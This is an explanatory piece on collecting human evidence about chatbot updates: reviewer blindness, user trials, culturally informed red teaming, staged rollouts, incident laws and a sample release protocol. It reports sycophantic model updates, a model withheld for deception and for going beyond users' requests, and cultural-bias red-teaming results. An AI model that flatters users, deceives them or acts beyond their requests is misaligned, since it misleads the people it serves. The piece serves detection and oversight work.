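People can overlook one fault because they are looking for another, even when they haven't seen an AI's verdict. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules (small abnormal growths). The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

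A later experiment is more worrying than the gorilla one because radiologists have a professional reason to notice what was missed. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of this research, reports that 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a large breast mass in the same scan.

Telling reviewers what to look for can still be useful, because people find more of a known fault when they search for it. Hults and colleagues also describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. But searching for one kind of fault may make reviewers miss others they did not expect.

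A company therefore needs some reviewers who search for known faults and others who examine the output with only an open question in mind. Hiring more observant people probably won't solve the problem, because a meta-analysis cited in the review found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing the unexpected. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals.

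They also caution that most of the medical studies don't clearly establish why people missed things. For example, some participants may have half expected an extra finding. Reading a chatbot's answer is also quite different from searching a scan, so the effect may not be the same size.

### Trials with real users

A randomised trial is one of the best ways to find out, before a system is released, what people will do with it. In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned people to groups of similar make-up, and scored the participants' decisions instead of the chatbots' replies.

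Neither simulated patients nor ordinary benchmarks predicted the failures that the trial exposed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". An evaluator reading only the transcript would not learn that this was why the person followed the advice.

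The number of participants determines how small a difference a trial can detect. For two equal groups and an outcome that is either a success or a failure, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the typical success rate and d is the difference we want to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d. If about half of people succeed, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 400 people per group. A trial with 50 per group could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group, enough to detect a difference of about 8 points if we treat the responses as independent.

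A trial also has to measure the right outcome. If the company asks only whether people liked the advice, flattering advice may well score highest. For a writing assistant, the company could compare the messages people send and ask the senders a week later what happened.

### Early testers and longer use

Early access takes fewer resources than a trial. After its flattering GPT-4o update failed, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model and give direct feedback before launch. These volunteers use the model for their own purposes, which helps them find problems a test writer would not think of. But they are likely to be enthusiasts, so the share who report a fault is a poor estimate of the share of all users who will encounter it.

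OpenAI informally calls its experts' hands-on sessions "vibe checks". These sessions depend on judgment and taste, so testers should write down their impressions separately before discussing them. If testers alternate between the old and new versions without knowing which is which, they can't dislike the new one merely because it is new.

Hands-on testing should also resemble ordinary use. People stop for lunch, return to a conversation the next day, and ask for the same kind of help many times. A tester who never took a break could not have found Claude Code's caching bug. But reliance on a chatbot may take months to develop, and no practical amount of testing before release will reveal it.

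### Red teaming by people with local knowledge

Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, and those who do this for AI companies often have similar training. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom reported working with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One interviewee warned that testing in several languages is not the same as testing across cultures.

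The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (IMDA, 2025) describes an exercise run by the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The exercise brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, to test four models for cultural bias. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

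The exercise had four stages:

1. In workshops, the experts identified the stereotypes that mattered most in their own countries.
2. The organisers designed a scoring system that rewarded testers for covering many kinds of bias with varied prompts.
3. Testers talked to the models in English and in a regional language, and trained annotators decided which of the flagged answers were harmful.
4. The organisers analysed the results, with the testers' help for the regional languages.

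The first stage is the most relevant here because people with local knowledge decided what to look for. India's experts added caste as a priority, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The testers acted as ordinary users instead of attackers. Positive-sounding questions, such as which Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

In person, testers flagged 2,209 answers and the annotators accepted 1,335 (60%). Online, they flagged 3,104 and the annotators accepted 1,887 (61%). The rejected flags may include false alarms, but annotators can also miss an offence that the tester correctly recognised. Having a second local person examine a sample of the rejected flags would be useful.

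These counts don't show how often the models are biased in normal use, because the testers were trying to find bias. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted cases from the in-person event took only one prompt, but the event's designers had encouraged single-prompt tests. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases, which suggests weaker safeguards in those languages, although the testers' language skills also affected the figure.

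IMDA called human testing and annotation "very resource-intensive" and planned to turn the results into automated benchmarks. This is a sensible way to reuse what people find, so long as people keep looking for faults the benchmarks don't contain. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports a second exercise with more than 80 people from 14 countries, this time to test whether applications leak private data.

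### Grading whole pieces of work

When an AI system produces a report, a contract or a working program, an expert can review all of it as they would a colleague's work. The company gives the expert the original request and all the files, and hides whether a person or an AI did the work. The expert should first say what they would do with the work, for example send it to the client, revise it or start again, and then fill in a rubric.

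METR's maintainers reviewed code in roughly this way and rejected many changes that had passed every automated test. The GDPval experts needed over an hour for each comparison, so at $100 an hour, 200 comparisons would cost more than $20,000. This kind of review therefore makes most sense for a sample of work that clients will rely on. The expert still can't tell whether the client will like the work, so it's worth asking a few clients as well.

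### Evidence after release

Some evidence exists only once people are using the new version. The simplest way to collect it is a feedback command that lets users send a comment along with the relevant conversation. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the faults of spring 2026 because people used Claude Code's feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. A thumbs-down is much less informative because engineers can't tell from it what happened.

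Companies can limit the harm from an undiscovered fault by releasing an update to a few users first and then waiting, which engineers call a soak period. But the first group may be too small to reveal a rare fault. If N people have the update, a share f of them meet the fault, and a share r of those report it, the expected number of reports is

N × f × r

Suppose a fault affects one user in 1,000, and one in 200 affected users reports it. A first stage with 20,000 users will produce 0.1 reports on average, and one with 200,000 users will produce one. A lack of reports in the first stage is therefore only weak evidence that the fault is absent. The company can learn more by asking a random sample of users how things are going instead of waiting for complaints. If a fault affects 2% of users, 300 replies will almost certainly include one from someone affected.

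Staff can also serve as early users, but only if they use the same version as customers. After the trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. Even then, software engineers at an AI company are unusual users who will probably not notice what confuses a retired teacher.

Follow-up interviews can capture later outcomes. When someone gets advice, a company could ask for permission to contact them again, agree on a date by which the result should be known, and begin the interview with "What happened?" It should show the person the old conversation only after they have answered, because the transcript may shape what they remember. Many people won't reply. It also helps to interview people who used the previous version of the chatbot and compare their outcomes, since friendships and illnesses change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

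### Reports from outsiders and legal duties

Researchers and users outside a company often find faults that it doesn't know about, but they may not know whom to tell and may fear legal trouble for testing the system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from software security, where many companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. It recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of reports and promise not to punish good-faith testing, and a way to pass reports to other developers whose systems may share the flaw.

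The third proposal is particularly useful when several products use the same model. A user may report a fault to the shop whose chatbot gave bad advice, when only the model's developer can fix it. Such a channel also attracts false alarms and duplicates, so a company that opens one needs to assign staff to sort the reports. Otherwise, the evidence can still get lost.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect data on performance throughout each system's lifetime. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to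 track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also gives the public a way to report incidents. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

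These laws mostly concern severe harm. Neither the EU's incident rules nor SB 53 would require a company to report that its chatbot had flattered millions of people or made a mother feel that her son was avoiding her. Most of the evidence about such faults will have to come from companies that collect it voluntarily.

### When only one person knows

Evidence can reach a company and still not affect its decision. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied one reason for this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate.

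In other groups, each member read all four bad points but only two of the good ones. Together, the four members still had the whole list and could have assembled it by talking, but only 24% of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best choice becomes clear only when people combine what each of them knows.

One explanation is that a group is more likely to discuss a fact that several members know. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, and n people know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

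1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. At a launch meeting, ten people may have seen the same favourable test scores while only one has spoken to the tester who felt uneasy.

Anthropic was slow to connect a jump in complaints in August 2025 to a traffic change that same day, and this delay resembles a hidden profile. The GPT-4o launch fits less well, since OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts and chose to give more weight to the A/B tests. Sharing information would not have been enough there without someone who had the authority to act on it.

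A company can reduce the first problem by having everyone write down, before the meeting, what they have noticed, particularly anything they think others don't know. The chair then reads out these notes before anyone presents the scores. The company can reduce the second problem by deciding beforehand who can pause a launch and what must happen during the pause.

### What the companies changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence of deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

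There is some evidence that OpenAI has kept the main promise. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that in September 2026 the company confirmed it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked it to do. OpenAI gave up a lot by doing so, because the model was more capable than its predecessors and OpenAI had planned to launch it within weeks.

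This is a change from May 2025, when OpenAI said that it had used tests of deception more to track progress than to block launches. But it doesn't show that testers' unease alone can stop a release. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers raised concerns during internal testing and that the model also performed poorly on alignment tests. The harder case would be a model that had excellent scores but felt wrong to its testers. GPT-5.1, which users found oddly overfamiliar, came out six months after the promise, and OpenAI didn't say in its account of the model whether testers had objected.

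After the problems with Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the tool's system prompt. Any change that might make the model less capable would also go through a soak period and a gradual rollout, and the company said it would improve its automated code reviewer.

These measures match the causes of the faults quite closely. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has kept its promises, because most of them concern what happens inside the company. With each major update, Anthropic could make them easier to check by publishing how long the soak period lasted and whether anyone paused the release.

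### Costs to the company and to test users

Gathering more evidence usually delays a release, and delay can hurt users too. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, a company shouldn't hold it back for three weeks to find out whether people like its tone. The company could release the fix to everyone and test any change of personality separately.

Privacy limits what a company can collect. A feedback command is better than letting staff browse conversations, because the user decides what to share. But a conversation about a family quarrel contains details about relatives who haven't agreed to share them. The company can remove names before anyone reads the conversation, limit who has access, and delete the text after the review.

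Test users can also come to harm. Bean and colleagues avoided much of this risk by using invented illnesses, though this made their study somewhat less realistic. A company can start with invented cases, move to low-stakes real ones, and allow riskier uses only if the earlier results are good. A/B tests deserve the same care, because participants may not realise they are trying out a new version. Red teamers and annotators may also have to read offensive material for hours, so they need to know this in advance and be free to stop.

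### A protocol for one chatbot update

Suppose a company has a chatbot with two million weekly users, many of whom want help with personal messages. The company has trained an update to sound warmer, and the update did well on automated tests. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | Who takes part | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on use | 12 testers, six hours each | Week 1 | $3,600 |
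| Separate verdicts | Two reviewers for each of 300 conversations | Week 1 | $3,000 |
| Randomised trial | 800 people, half on each version | Weeks 2 and 3 | $12,000 |
| Gradual rollout | 20,000 users, then 200,000, then everyone | Weeks 4 and 5 | Staff time |
| Follow-up interviews | 100 users | Three months later | $3,000 |

The total is $21,600, or about one cent per weekly user, plus staff time and a three-week delay before the rollout.

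Before testing starts, the product manager writes a page that names the decision, the people it could affect and the person who can pause the launch. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for documenting an AI judge, and several are useful here, such as "What do the criteria miss?" Embodiment is outside the paper's scope, so the manager adds a question about how the messages will sound to the people who receive them.

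The 12 testers include regular users and several older people who receive more of these messages than they write. They use the old and new versions on alternate days, for their own tasks, without knowing which is which. Each evening they write down what they noticed, without seeing one another's notes. Three of them write that one version always seems to take their side.

Reviewers and the AI judge assess the same 300 conversations separately. The company chose most of these because the right answer depends on unstated context, and picked the rest at random. Reviewers first say how they would feel if they received the message, then fill in the rubric. Once all verdicts are final, the company compares them. The judge has caught a wrong date that both reviewers overlooked, but it has passed 20 messages that a reviewer found cold or manipulative.

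The person with the power to pause the launch now has a suspicion to test. The company writes 200 prompts in which users describe quarrels that were mostly their own fault. The old version takes the user's side in 60 of them and the new version in 110. The AI judge can do this counting because the testers described in their notes what to look for.

This is enough to send the update back for more training without exposing 800 people to it. The company then repeats the first week with the new version and 12 new testers, because the original testers would be looking for flattery and might miss other problems. Two of the original testers also return to check that the flattery is gone.

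The retrained version passes, so the company moves on to the trial. Participants bring a message that they need to write that week, and the company excludes emergencies and anything involving violence or self-harm. It records how much people like the advice, but it won't approve the launch on high ratings alone. A week later, it asks participants what they sent and what happened. With 400 people on each version, the smallest difference the trial can detect in the share who regret their message is about 10 percentage points. If only half of them reply, that rises to about 14 points.

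At the launch meeting, the chair reads out the written observations before showing the scores. Any unexplained concern can delay the release for five working days while someone investigates it, and a longer delay requires further evidence. This time nobody objects, and the rollout begins. At each stage of the rollout, the company reads the complaints and also contacts 300 randomly chosen users.

Three months later, an interviewer calls some of the people who used the new version to write a difficult message. One says that his mother replied politely, but his sister later told him their mother was hurt that he hadn't phoned. With his permission, the company adds a short, anonymous account to the material it gives its AI judge. When another user asks for help telling a parent serious news, the judge can now check whether the chatbot asked how the family usually shares such news.
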